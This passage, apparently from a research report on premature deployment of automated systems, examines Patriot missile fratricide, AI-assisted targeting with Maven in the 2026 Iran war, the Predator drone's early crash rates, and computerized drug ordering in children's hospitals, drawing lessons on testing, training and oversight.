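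| Supervision | One minute to decide, with little view of the wider airspace | Tactical director did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic |
| Stopping | Abort possible, but no record of whether the crew considered it | Abort possible; Army board and Hawley disagree on whether to expect it |
| Recovery | Impossible | Impossible |

Commanders introduced the standby procedure as a safety measure. It added a human decision to an automatic system, but the person making that decision misunderstood its effect. Rehearsing the order once, with the missiles disconnected, would probably have revealed the problem.

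The case supports the claim that missing routines matter, since several were absent before the accidents. It fits less well with the prediction that accidents come early, because Patriot was 19 years old in 2003 and crews had first used its automatic mode in combat 12 years earlier. In Hawley's account, early success led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. Complacency fits the history at least as well as inexperience does, although firing automatically among so many friendly aircraft was arguably a new use.

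### The Navy's alternative

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human input, but the Navy and Army prepare people to use these systems differently. CSET compares the two systems to study automation bias, or uncritical trust in what an automated system reports. While the Army made automatic engagement the default, the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. The Navy also warned in a 1991 training manual that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be malfunctioning.

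CSET gives no accident rates for Patriot or Aegis, which limits what we can learn from comparing two organizations with similar machines and opposite habits. The best-known Aegis accident, the *Vincennes*'s shootdown of an airliner in 1988, was far deadlier than any Patriot accident in Iraq. The crew, who reported the climbing airliner as descending, were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before. They fired about four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

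CSET concludes that users can misread a system under extreme stress even when their training encourages skepticism. That is plausible, but the manual it quotes was published three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual also required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF reply. Under that rule, a Navy crew that doubted its IFF equipment might still have fired on the Tornado.

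Leaving the decision to a person was therefore not much of a safeguard in itself. The crew itself launched the missile at the Tornado, and CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The Patriot crews accepted false information from their system, whereas the *Vincennes* crew had correct information and reported the opposite. In both cases, the crews had minutes or less to decide and no quick, independent way to check the most important fact.

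### Were the decisive errors made in acquisition?

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that by the time a crew sat down at the screen, it was too late to prevent the shootdowns. Ding traces Patriot's identification problems to at least 1985, when Raytheon, a contractor that followed the waterfall model, won a contract to modernize the software. On this view, operators with more experience would still have had too little time and information to overrule the system. An Army Research Laboratory review after the shootdowns partly supports this view. The review set out to examine the operators' vigilance but warned against blaming them too much, because flawed early concepts had become difficult and expensive to correct.

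Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The U.S. Air Force scheduled the flights, which carried more than 120,000 people, with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit. Kessel Run develops software in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The tool began to fail intermittently because the evacuation needed more flights than it could handle. Within 12 hours the team had made several fixes, testing them in a staging area while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed.

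Ding acknowledges that this is one success in one operation, and the stakes were different. A scheduling mistake might have sent up an aircraft without refueling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Kabul is also awkward evidence against the routines explanation, because rehearsing a change on a copy and assigning someone to talk to users are supporting routines, which the Air Force happened to place in its software unit.

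For Patriot, Ding's argument is strongest on misclassification, because a crew in the field could not redesign the IFF system or work out for themselves why their radars were showing missiles that did not exist. It is much weaker on the missing communications equipment, the codes that nobody loaded and the improvised standby procedure, which better software development would not necessarily have fixed. The Army had fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that kept automatic mode off, so an institution can compensate to some extent for a design it knows to be brittle. But Hawley reports that even after the Army reformed its training and added oversight, similar errors still occurred in tests of new software when events departed from the script.

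I don't think the routines explanation and Ding's exclude each other, but an inquiry that starts on the day of deployment starts too late. Refusing to field a weapon until it passes its tests is a release routine, and in earlier rounds of Patriot development the Army had pressed ahead with production despite major problems in testing. If the buyer's acceptance tests count as supporting routines, much of the routines explanation holds, but it becomes harder to distinguish from Ding's.

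### AI-assisted targeting in Iran, 2026

Patriot made 11 engagements in a month. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, the United States used a system called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The software company Palantir supplies the system, which combines intelligence data and lets staff plan strikes in one program. Anthropic's Claude is one component, according to Defense One (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. A system that proposes targets for people to approve is closer to Patriot's semi-automatic mode than to its automatic one.

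A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That rate suggests how much reviewing there was to do, though not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people work in parallel. Kane and Chaudhry argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. It halved the staff of its operational testing office in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release.

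In the latest public test data, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%, according to Air Force Times. AI has improved greatly since then, so these figures may be badly out of date, but Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody outside the program can tell. The Army had test results for Patriot and did not act on them, whereas independent results for the current version of Maven may not exist.

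On that first day, an American strike also hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A U.N. mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and press reports put the number of children at about 120. Public information about the causes comes from journalists citing officials and an unreleased Pentagon review. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the most detail. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed bright walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible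 for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

Sources disagree about AI's role in the strike. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes Bloomberg's account of the review as listing overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts, a much weaker claim than the headline makes. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from outdated information, and Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence points to broader failures in the targeting system rather than a discrete AI error. Analysts using the same outdated file without AI could have made the same mistake.

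If the reports are right, the failures were in local knowledge and supervision. Staff expected the software to make a check that its supplier says it was never meant to make, so no one may have been responsible for it. The Pentagon's findings could settle that. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would publish nothing before the November 3 elections. The inquiry was still unpublished on October 23, according to EconoTimes.

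## The Predator drone's early crash record

The U.S. Air Force records both crashes and flying hours for the Predator, a drone that crews fly from the ground, so researchers can calculate its crash rate and see whether accidents were most frequent early on. Nobody can yet check this for AI agents, and no public figure relates Maven's mistakes to the number of targets its users have approved.

### From demonstration to combat

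The Predator first flew in June 1994 and entered Air Force service the next year. The Pentagon acquired it as an "advanced concept technology demonstration", a type of program meant to get promising equipment to users quickly. According to *Birds of Prey* (Nullmeyer, Herz and colleagues, 2007), many drones of the period went straight from development into operations without the classic acquisition and fielding program. The Predator was flying over Kosovo by 1999, and it later flew over Afghanistan and Iraq.

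Commanders wanted the Predator in combat immediately, so the military ordered significant numbers of an early configuration meant for operational testing. Research summarized in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) found that this hurry influenced the design of the ground control station, the purchase of technical manuals and the first training courses.

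*Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020) traces ten Air Force and Navy drone programs and finds that the services adopted drones that solved a military problem and had steady funding. Predator crews flew fewer than 3,000 hours in 1997 and almost 60,000 in 2006, yet the Air Force could still meet only about a third of requests for Predator surveillance. The service could expand flights only as fast as it could train crews, so many of the people flying were new to the aircraft.

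### Who was flying

The Predator was much less autonomous than an AI agent. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes a pilot using a joystick and rudder pedals and looking through a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view. The aircraft also had an autopilot, but the pilot's main display did not show whether it was on. The joystick had no effect while the autopilot was on, and the pilot had to go through four menus to turn the autopilot off, which took about seven seconds.

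The Air Force's larger Global Hawk was closer to an autonomous agent than the Predator was. Planners spent three to five weeks programming and validating each entire flight, including takeoff and landing, and the crew mostly monitored the aircraft. Even so, a bug in the planning software once put a taxi speed of 155 knots into a plan, and nobody noticed. When the crew told the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated, missed a turn and ran off the runway.

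### Crashes per 100,000 hours

The Air Force calls its most serious accidents Class A mishaps. In the Predator's early years these were accidents that destroyed an aircraft, killed someone or caused at least $1 million of damage. Predators had 15 in fiscal years 1997 to 2003 and another 15 in the next three years.

Accidents per year therefore more than doubled, but Nullmeyer and colleagues found that the rate per flight hour in the later period was less than half the earlier one. Each period had 15 accidents, so crews must have flown more than twice as many hours in the second. The fleet had flown 140,735 hours by the end of fiscal 2005 and about 200,000 by the end of 2006. These totals, combined with that ratio, give the limits in the first two rows of the table.

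| Fiscal years | Aircraft | Class A mishaps | Mishaps per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | Predator | 15 | over 22 |
| 2004–2006 | Predator | 15 | under 12 |
| 2011 | All Air Force drones | 13 | 3.83 |
| 2017 | Reaper | 4 | 1.4 |

The 2011 figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft). The figure for the Reaper, or Predator B, the Predator's larger successor, is based on four accidents in 292,000 hours, as reported in Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018). The last two rows include newer aircraft, so they do not continue the Predator's own record. The Air Force also raised the damage threshold to $2 million starting in fiscal 2010, which removed some accidents from the count.

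The first two rows are enough for a rough estimate of how fast the Predator's accident rate fell. Under the learning curve described earlier, the total number of accidents grows in proportion to E^(1−b), where E is cumulative flying hours and b is the speed of learning. It took at most about 67,000 hours to reach 15 accidents and about 200,000 to reach 30. Tripling the hours doubled the accidents, so

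3^(1−b) = 2, which gives b ≈ 0.37.

Each doubling of experience then cuts the accident rate by at least about 23%. Nullmeyer and colleagues also cite an estimate of 32 mishaps per 100,000 hours up to 2003, which would make b about 0.5 and the cut about 30%. Two periods aren't enough to test whether the curve has the right shape, since some value of b will fit any two totals. But b is well below 1, so crashes rose along with flying hours.

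### Crewed aircraft at the same age

In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack jets. Jaussi and Hoffmann consider this comparison incomplete because accident rates generally fall as a fleet accumulates hours. At the start of those five years, the Predator fleet had flown 17,476 hours and the A-10 fleet nearly 3.8 million.

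Nullmeyer and colleagues compared the Predator's accident rates with those of the F-16 fighter from 1977 to 1984, starting each record in the first year the aircraft flew more than 5,000 hours. The rates followed very similar patterns. This weakens the case that rushed deployment caused the Predator's crashes, because the F-16 entered service through a more conventional program. Newness alone might explain both records. But fighter pilots do much more dangerous flying than drone crews circling over a road, so the Predator arguably should have had a lower accident rate. Settling the question would require comparing the Predator with a similar drone that the military introduced slowly.

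### Disagreement about causes

Researchers have repeatedly classified the causes of these accidents, with very different results. The Defense Science Board's 2004 drone study attributed 17% of drone mishaps to human error. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable studied overlapping years and found that human factors were among the causes of 68% of mishaps across the services.

Several of the studies used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts failures into four levels: unsafe acts by the crew, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organizational influences. An investigator who finds that a pilot pressed the wrong key is also supposed to examine the keyboard's design, the squadron's supervision and the training budget.

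| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | 12 Predator Class A accidents, 1999–2003 | Human factors 67%, aircraft 42%, maintenance 17% (causes overlap) |
| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable | 42 Air Force drone mishaps, 38 of them Predators, up to 2003; HFACS | Human factors in 79% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 95 Predator mishaps and near misses, fiscal 1997–2005; HFACS | Crew failures in 51% |
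| Giese, Carr and Chahl | 52 Predator and Reaper Class A mishaps, 2004–2012; HFACS | Human error in 42% |

The studies disagree partly because some include minor damage and near misses, and partly because they differ on whether an accident can have more than one cause. Of the first 15 Predator mishaps, the Air Force Safety Center attributed nine mainly to equipment and six to operators. But four of the six operator errors also involved a badly designed interface, so equipment was a cause in 13 of the 15. A summary could give either count as the share of accidents caused by equipment.

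Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, come closest to measuring the institution's role. They looked for failures that often occurred together and concluded that organizational factors and the technological environment were behind most mishaps. This partly supports the case for routines, though their category of organizational factors covers much more than missing routines. They also had no uneventful flights to compare with the mishaps.

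### A handover near Nogales, 2006

Predator crews regularly pass control of an aircraft from one console or ground station to another. A Predator B belonging to U.S. Customs and Border Protection crashed in Arizona after one of these handovers. The crew was flying it from a station with two nearly identical consoles, one normally for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The levers looked the same on both but could have different functions depending on which console was flying the aircraft, according to Aviation Accident Summaries. The accident developed as follows:

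1. Before the flight, the pilot's console had trouble linking to the aircraft. Staff swapped cards between the consoles instead of replacing the one in the pilot's console, as the Aviation Safety Network entry records.
2. The drone took off on the evening of April 24. Its pilot had 3,571 hours of flying experience but only 27 on this type, according to the accident brief by the NTSB, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board.
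3. During the night, the pilot switched control to the camera operator's console without following the checklist. The switch closed the fuel valve.
4. The engine lost all power, and at about 3:50 a.m. the drone hit the ground northwest of Nogales airport. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. The board also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and the agency's weak oversight of its drone program. In terms of the six control points, the agency set a sensible limit on authority but did not enforce it, and it lacked a working release check that would have kept a drone with a faulty console on the ground.

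Williams had already described two similar events in December 2004. In one, a Predator crew did the handover steps in the wrong order, turned off the engine and the stability system, and lost the aircraft. In the other, during a Coast Guard test of the Altair, a close relative of the Predator B, the receiving station had a fuel switch in the wrong position and the engine stopped, but the aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. A console that could not take control until its levers matched the other console's would have protected even a pilot who forgot the checklist, so Jeffrey Ding's argument about design applies here too.

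Crews can also crash an aircraft while following a checklist. In June 2016, an Air Force crew in Nevada took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet without realizing that someone had set the autopilot's minimum altitude to 9,000. When the aircraft began to climb, the pilot took it for a malfunction and used a command that disabled the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then reduced power and went back to the handover checklist while the Reaper slowed, stalled and spiraled to the ground. Investigators faulted the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft.

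### Why the accident rate fell

The Air Force's own explanations for the falling accident rate differ in emphasis. One of its analysts credited better pilot training and changes to the airframe. In Torch's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, which covers the same figures, a safety engineer credited design and re-engineering. Air Force Times links the fall to crews' growing practice and adds that the rate had leveled out by 2018.

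In Nullmeyer and colleagues' counts, accidents that the Safety Center attributed mainly to equipment or maintenance fell from nine in the first period to three in the second. Flying hours more than doubled, so the rate of these accidents fell by at least five-sixths. Accidents attributed to operators rose from six to 12, so their rate may have hardly fallen, though it fell by about 40% if the estimate of 32 mishaps per 100,000 hours is right. Most of the early improvement therefore seems to have come from keeping the aircraft working, and relatively little from how crews flew it.

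This doesn't show whether engineers improved the parts or mechanics got better at replacing them. A more recent accident shows why the two are hard to separate. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports that a Reaper's propeller separated from its engine, most likely because a retaining ring failed. The ring had a history of excessive wear, but the Air Force replaced it only every 3,000 flight hours, and this one was about halfway through that interval. Either a design change, such as a stronger ring, or a better routine, such as more frequent replacement, might have saved the aircraft.

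The evidence on training is better. Crew errors from 2004 to 2006 included missing checklist steps, misunderstanding the system and attempting tasks the crews had not been trained for. At the end of 2006, the Air Force refocused crew training on these weaknesses. *Training Interventions to Reduce Air Force Predator Mishaps* (Nullmeyer and Montijo, 2009) reports that mishaps attributed to operators then fell in fiscal 2007 and 2008, although mishaps overall increased. Easier missions probably don't explain the fall, since they should have made other kinds of accident rarer too. But the Air Force changed the training after an unusually bad run, and such runs often end on their own. The crews it had hired in a hurry were also gaining experience in those two years.

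Experience can also come from another organization. In Jaussi and Hoffmann's data, the A-7 attack jet's accident rate did not fall early on as the other aircraft's rates did, probably in part because the Navy had flown it first and the Air Force started with a more mature aircraft. Similarly, the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs meet mission goals safe and on time* credits the Predator with helping to establish safe procedures that the Air Force then applied to its other drones. The Reaper benefited from those procedures, but it also had a sturdier design with more backup systems, so we can't tell from its lower accident rate how much the procedures contributed.

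Whether the flying became easier is harder to assess. The Predator gained missiles in 2002, which if anything made its missions more demanding. But longer flights also lower the accident rate per hour, because an aircraft takes off, lands and is handed over only a few times however long it stays up. Accident rates per flight and per handover would help distinguish safer flights from longer ones.

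## Computerized ordering in two children's hospitals

Two American children's hospitals come closer to providing what the Predator's record lacks, a comparison between similar systems introduced quickly and slowly. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved its drug orders from paper to computer over six days in October 2002. Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same product in 2003, after its leaders had discussed Pittsburgh's problems with the leaders there. The death rate among children transferred from other hospitals more than doubled in Pittsburgh but did not rise in Seattle.

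### The paper routine

In computerized physician order entry (CPOE), doctors type orders for a patient, especially drug orders, into a computer instead of writing them by hand. Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system*, describe the paper routine at a hospital in Riyadh. A doctor wrote the order and a nurse faxed it to a small pharmacy serving the intensive care unit. A pharmacist checked it, consulted the doctor if necessary, copied it out and dispensed the drug. CPOE makes every order legible and complete, and the software can warn of an allergy or a wrong dose.

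With an order-entry system, a doctor still chooses each drug, so the system is not an AI agent. But a hospital that requires every order to go through the software gives it a kind of authority, because patients can get drugs only as fast as the software and the staff who work with it allow.

### Deaths before and after

In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether computerized order entry saved lives in Pittsburgh. They studied 1,942 children whom other hospitals had sent there for specialized care. The children's median age was nine months (Carr and First, *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, 2014), and 57% needed intensive care (*Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, 2007).

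| Period | Children | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months before | 1,394 | 39 | 2.80% |
| 5 months after | 548 | 36 | 6.57% |

At the old death rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, about 21 fewer than actually did. Around 107 children arrived each month before the change and 110 after, so there was no surge of transfers.

The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors. They rose by a factor of

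(36/512) ÷ (39/1,355) ≈ 2.4.

After adjusting for other predictors of death, Han and colleagues estimated this odds ratio at 3.28 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The adjustment made the increase larger, which suggests that the children who came after the change were, if anything, slightly less ill on the measures the hospital recorded. The later period ran through the winter, but a comparison of matching five-month periods still linked order entry to higher mortality, according to *CODE PINK* (2006), an article in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

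Meanwhile, another study at the hospital found that adverse drug events, or injuries caused by drugs, had fallen. The hospital had bought the system to prevent drug errors, and by that measure it was working.

### How an order slowed down

Joseph Carcillo, one of the doctors who wrote the mortality study, described several delays in an interview, *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). Together with the other accounts, it allows a reconstruction of what happened when a very sick child arrived:

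1. The doctor waited for registration. Staff could no longer order drugs while the child was still on the way, because the system accepted orders only for patients who had arrived and whom the hospital had registered.
2. The doctor entered the orders. Writing one by hand took seconds, but the computer could require 10 to 20 clicks. The hospital had no working order sets, which are prepared bundles of orders that a doctor can select together.
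3. A nurse activated each order at a computer.
4. A pharmacist reviewed it. In the meantime the system locked the doctor out, so if the child got worse, the doctor had to wait before ordering anything else.
5. The drug came from a central pharmacy. Previously, a nurse could take what was needed from a cabinet near the bed and prepare it immediately.

The delays added up because each step had to wait for the one before. If a child needed six drugs and each order took three minutes instead of ten seconds, the typing alone would take 18 minutes instead of one. Screens also froze at times, and doctors and nurses working at computers had less time to watch the child.

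Before the change, patients generally received antibiotics and other urgent drugs within government-approved time limits. Afterwards, fewer than half got critical antibiotics and vasoactive infusions (drips that support blood pressure) in time, according to a passage from the study in Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). This is probably the best evidence that the rollout itself did harm, because treatment delays could explain how the software led to deaths, but it doesn't prove that the late drugs killed anyone.

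On an ordinary ward, a second check is usually worth a short wait. The Pittsburgh hospital used the same procedure for emergencies, partly because it wanted to be among the first American children's hospitals to enter all its orders by computer. Carcillo thought another way to get urgent drugs would be ideal, but expected the hospital to reply that it might then as well not have the system.

Preparation for the launch was limited. The vendor had built the software for general medical and surgical wards, and staff attended one compulsory three-hour training session in the three months before launch. The hospital could have found most of the delays in advance by timing a mock admission, from the call about a transfer to the first dose. By this report's definition of premature deployment, the hospital was arguably ready to use order entry for routine prescriptions but not for children who needed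 drugs within minutes.

Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, objected that the hospital had changed five things at once. It had stopped accepting orders before registration, moved dispensing to a central pharmacy, put more distance between doctors and nurses while they dealt with orders, reassigned staff roles and introduced the software. The other four changes are a good reason not to blame the software alone. They do less to excuse the rollout, since the hospital made all five changes and, through several of them, removed routines that had worked, much like the older factories in McElheran and colleagues' study.

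### Seattle's preparations

Leaders of the two hospitals met before Seattle's launch to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. To address Pittsburgh's specific problems, Seattle prepared standard order sets, kept a way to obtain drugs outside the system in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Han and colleagues did not publish until December 2005, so a hospital that launched when Seattle did but relied on medical journals would have learned of the deaths about two years too late to take these precautions.

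Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, studied 2,533 admissions to Seattle's pediatric intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the launch. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46% overall and from 9.6% to 6.29% among the 284 children transferred from elsewhere, but neither fall was statistically significant. The researchers also found no increase in the first five months after the launch, the length of Pittsburgh's follow-up.

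The two hospitals seem to have used the same product. The U.S. Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality writes in its summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues that Pittsburgh had implemented "the same CPOE system". Pittsburgh's system came from Cerner, a large supplier of hospital software.

It is less clear how differently the two hospitals had configured the software. Sutcliffe, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)*, reviewed 20 studies of electronic prescribing for children and classed Seattle's software as customized and Pittsburgh's as unmodified. But they also put another paper about the Pittsburgh hospital, *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management*, in the customized group. The contrast may therefore partly reflect how each paper described the software, since a team explaining a rise in deaths has more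 reason to emphasize missing features than a team reporting a success.

### Few deaths and different patients

The percentages for Seattle's transferred children imply 12 deaths among 125 before the launch and 10 among 159 after it, an unadjusted odds ratio of about 0.63 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.26 to 1.5). So order entry in Seattle might have prevented many deaths or caused a few, but a doubling of the odds of death is hard to reconcile with these figures. The same calculation for Pittsburgh gives an interval of about 1.5 to 3.9. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the hospitals, even with so few deaths.

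Differences between the patients could explain some of the difference in results. Seattle's figures cover only children in intensive care, while Pittsburgh's cover all transferred children, including those who went to an ordinary ward. This is presumably why transferred children died more than three times as often in Seattle as in Pittsburgh even before either hospital introduced computerized ordering. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven specialists and concluded that the studies were "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable".

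The Pittsburgh result may also reflect selection. When many hospitals install similar software, one may have a terrible five months by bad luck, and that hospital is more likely to become the subject of a paper. But hospitals also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"* (Sittig, Ash and colleagues, 2006) praised the Pittsburgh doctors' courage in publishing and said setbacks of this kind were all too common elsewhere. Pittsburgh may therefore have been an outlier, or it may have differed from other hospitals only in counting and reporting its deaths.

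Two later rollouts make the comparison depend a little less on one pair of hospitals. The Riyadh hospital introduced order entry in its adult intensive care unit first, while Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California introduced it throughout the hospital at once.

| Hospital and year | Preparation | What stayed outside the system | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2002 | Three months; no working order sets | No quick route for urgent drugs | 2.80% to 6.57% (transferred children) |
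| Seattle, 2003 | Joint review with Pittsburgh; order sets | Emergency drugs | 4.22% to 3.46% (intensive care; not significant) |
| Riyadh, 2006 | One year; order sets and training | Diet orders and blood transfusions | 23.4% to 20.8% (intensive care; no change after adjustment) |
| Packard, 2007 | 18 months; 300 order sets | Orders for critically ill premature babies, for six months | About 20% lower (whole hospital) |

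Packard also launched abruptly, which suggests that speed was not the decisive mistake in Pittsburgh. But Packard's staff ran the system alongside the paper process before the launch, as Christopher Longhurst, the doctor who led the mortality study there, explained in Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010). Like Pittsburgh, Packard had trouble with registration, and it left orders for critically ill premature babies on paper because it couldn't register them fast enough. It also tracked mortality during the rollout because of what had happened in Pittsburgh, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety*.

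Schneider and colleagues objected that other changes made at the same time in Pittsburgh made it unfair to blame order entry for deaths there. The same objection applies to crediting order entry with the whole drop in the death rate at Packard. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) mentions that the hospital was also changing its intensive care staffing, setting up rapid response teams and starting a training program for nurses.

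If the learning-curve explanation is right, the harm should have come early and then faded. The Pittsburgh follow-up ended after five months, too soon to show whether it did. Two studies in Sutcliffe and colleagues' review measured errors both soon after launch and later, and both found larger benefits later. In Riyadh, deaths did not rise significantly even in the first month, but that month included only 75 patients, so the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 0.4 to 3.2.

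Longhurst argued that how a hospital implements order entry matters more than which product it buys. He cited simulated tests at 62 American hospitals, in which the systems caught only half of the flawed orders that would have killed a patient. Some vendors' products appeared at both the best and the worst hospitals. Longhurst called this proof that the software was not the problem, which goes too far. By his own account, a hospital has to configure tens of thousands of settings, and a product that depends on so many correct settings is easy to configure dangerously, which Jeffrey Ding would count as a failure of design.

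### Fewer drug injuries on average

Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled studies that compared order entry with paper. Six of the studies counted preventable adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by medication errors. Hospitals with order entry had about half as many (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Sixteen studies counted the errors themselves and found almost the same reduction (risk ratio 0.46). The designs were weak, since 13 of the 16 only compared one period with another, as the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies did.

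We can learn little from this average about a case like Pittsburgh's. Nuckols and colleagues left out studies on children, who make up only 6% of hospital patients and whose inclusion would have made the results harder to combine. They also didn't count a drug given at the wrong time as a medication error, reasoning that many common drugs can be an hour or two late without much effect. That is sensible for blood pressure pills on an adult ward, but the doctors in Pittsburgh were worried specifically about delays.

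Sutcliffe and colleagues' review partly fills the gap for children. Of its 15 studies that measured medication errors, 13 found fewer errors after the change, nine of them significantly fewer. Three of the review's 20 studies pointed to some kind of harm. These included two of the four studies of unmodified commercial packages, but none of the eight studies of customized packages. These numbers are very small, and the Pittsburgh papers show that the classification isn't always reliable.

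Computerized order entry can greatly reduce injuries on average and still increase them at some hospitals. Suppose 100 hospitals each have 100 preventable drug injuries a year. After they install order entry, injuries fall to 40 at 95 of them and double to 200 at the other five. The total still drops by 52%, from 10,000 to 4,800. That average would justify recommending the technology, but a hospital would also want to know what the five did differently. Nuckols and colleagues could not identify what separates good rollouts from bad ones, because the studies they reviewed seldom reported how hospitals had implemented order entry. They found no significant difference in how far errors fell between hospital-wide launches and more limited ones, which is mild evidence against the view that a staged release makes a big difference.

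By then the U.S. government was paying hospitals to adopt the technology, under a 2009 law that set aside up to $29 billion over ten years for electronic records. The share of general hospitals with at least a basic records system that included order entry for drugs rose from about 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012. Longhurst worried that the payments encouraged hospitals to install order entry quickly instead of properly, and that too few people had experience with it to help all the other hospitals at once. The payments did not supply what Horowitz calls organizational capital.

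### Testing AI on a hospital's own patients

Hospitals now face a similar choice with predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or of returning to hospital. A model that works well in one place can fail in another where the patients differ. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 article on evaluating medical AI, gives the example of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic records. When outsiders tested it, *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, far below its advertised performance. (The score is the probability that the model rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it.)

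Nong and colleagues analyzed responses from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey and published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2025, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records.

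In the U.S. government brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) added data from the next year's survey. Their 2023 figures differ slightly from Nong's.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive AI | 66% | 71% |
| Users that had tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Users that had tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
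| Accuracy testing, members of multi-hospital systems | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy testing, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |

Testing is becoming more common overall, but not at independent hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 59% of independent hospitals and 24% of system members did not report testing most of it for accuracy. But only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of system members. The share of all hospitals that used it without reporting such testing was therefore similar in the two groups, at roughly 22% of independent hospitals (0.37 × 0.59) and 21% of system members (0.86 × 0.24).

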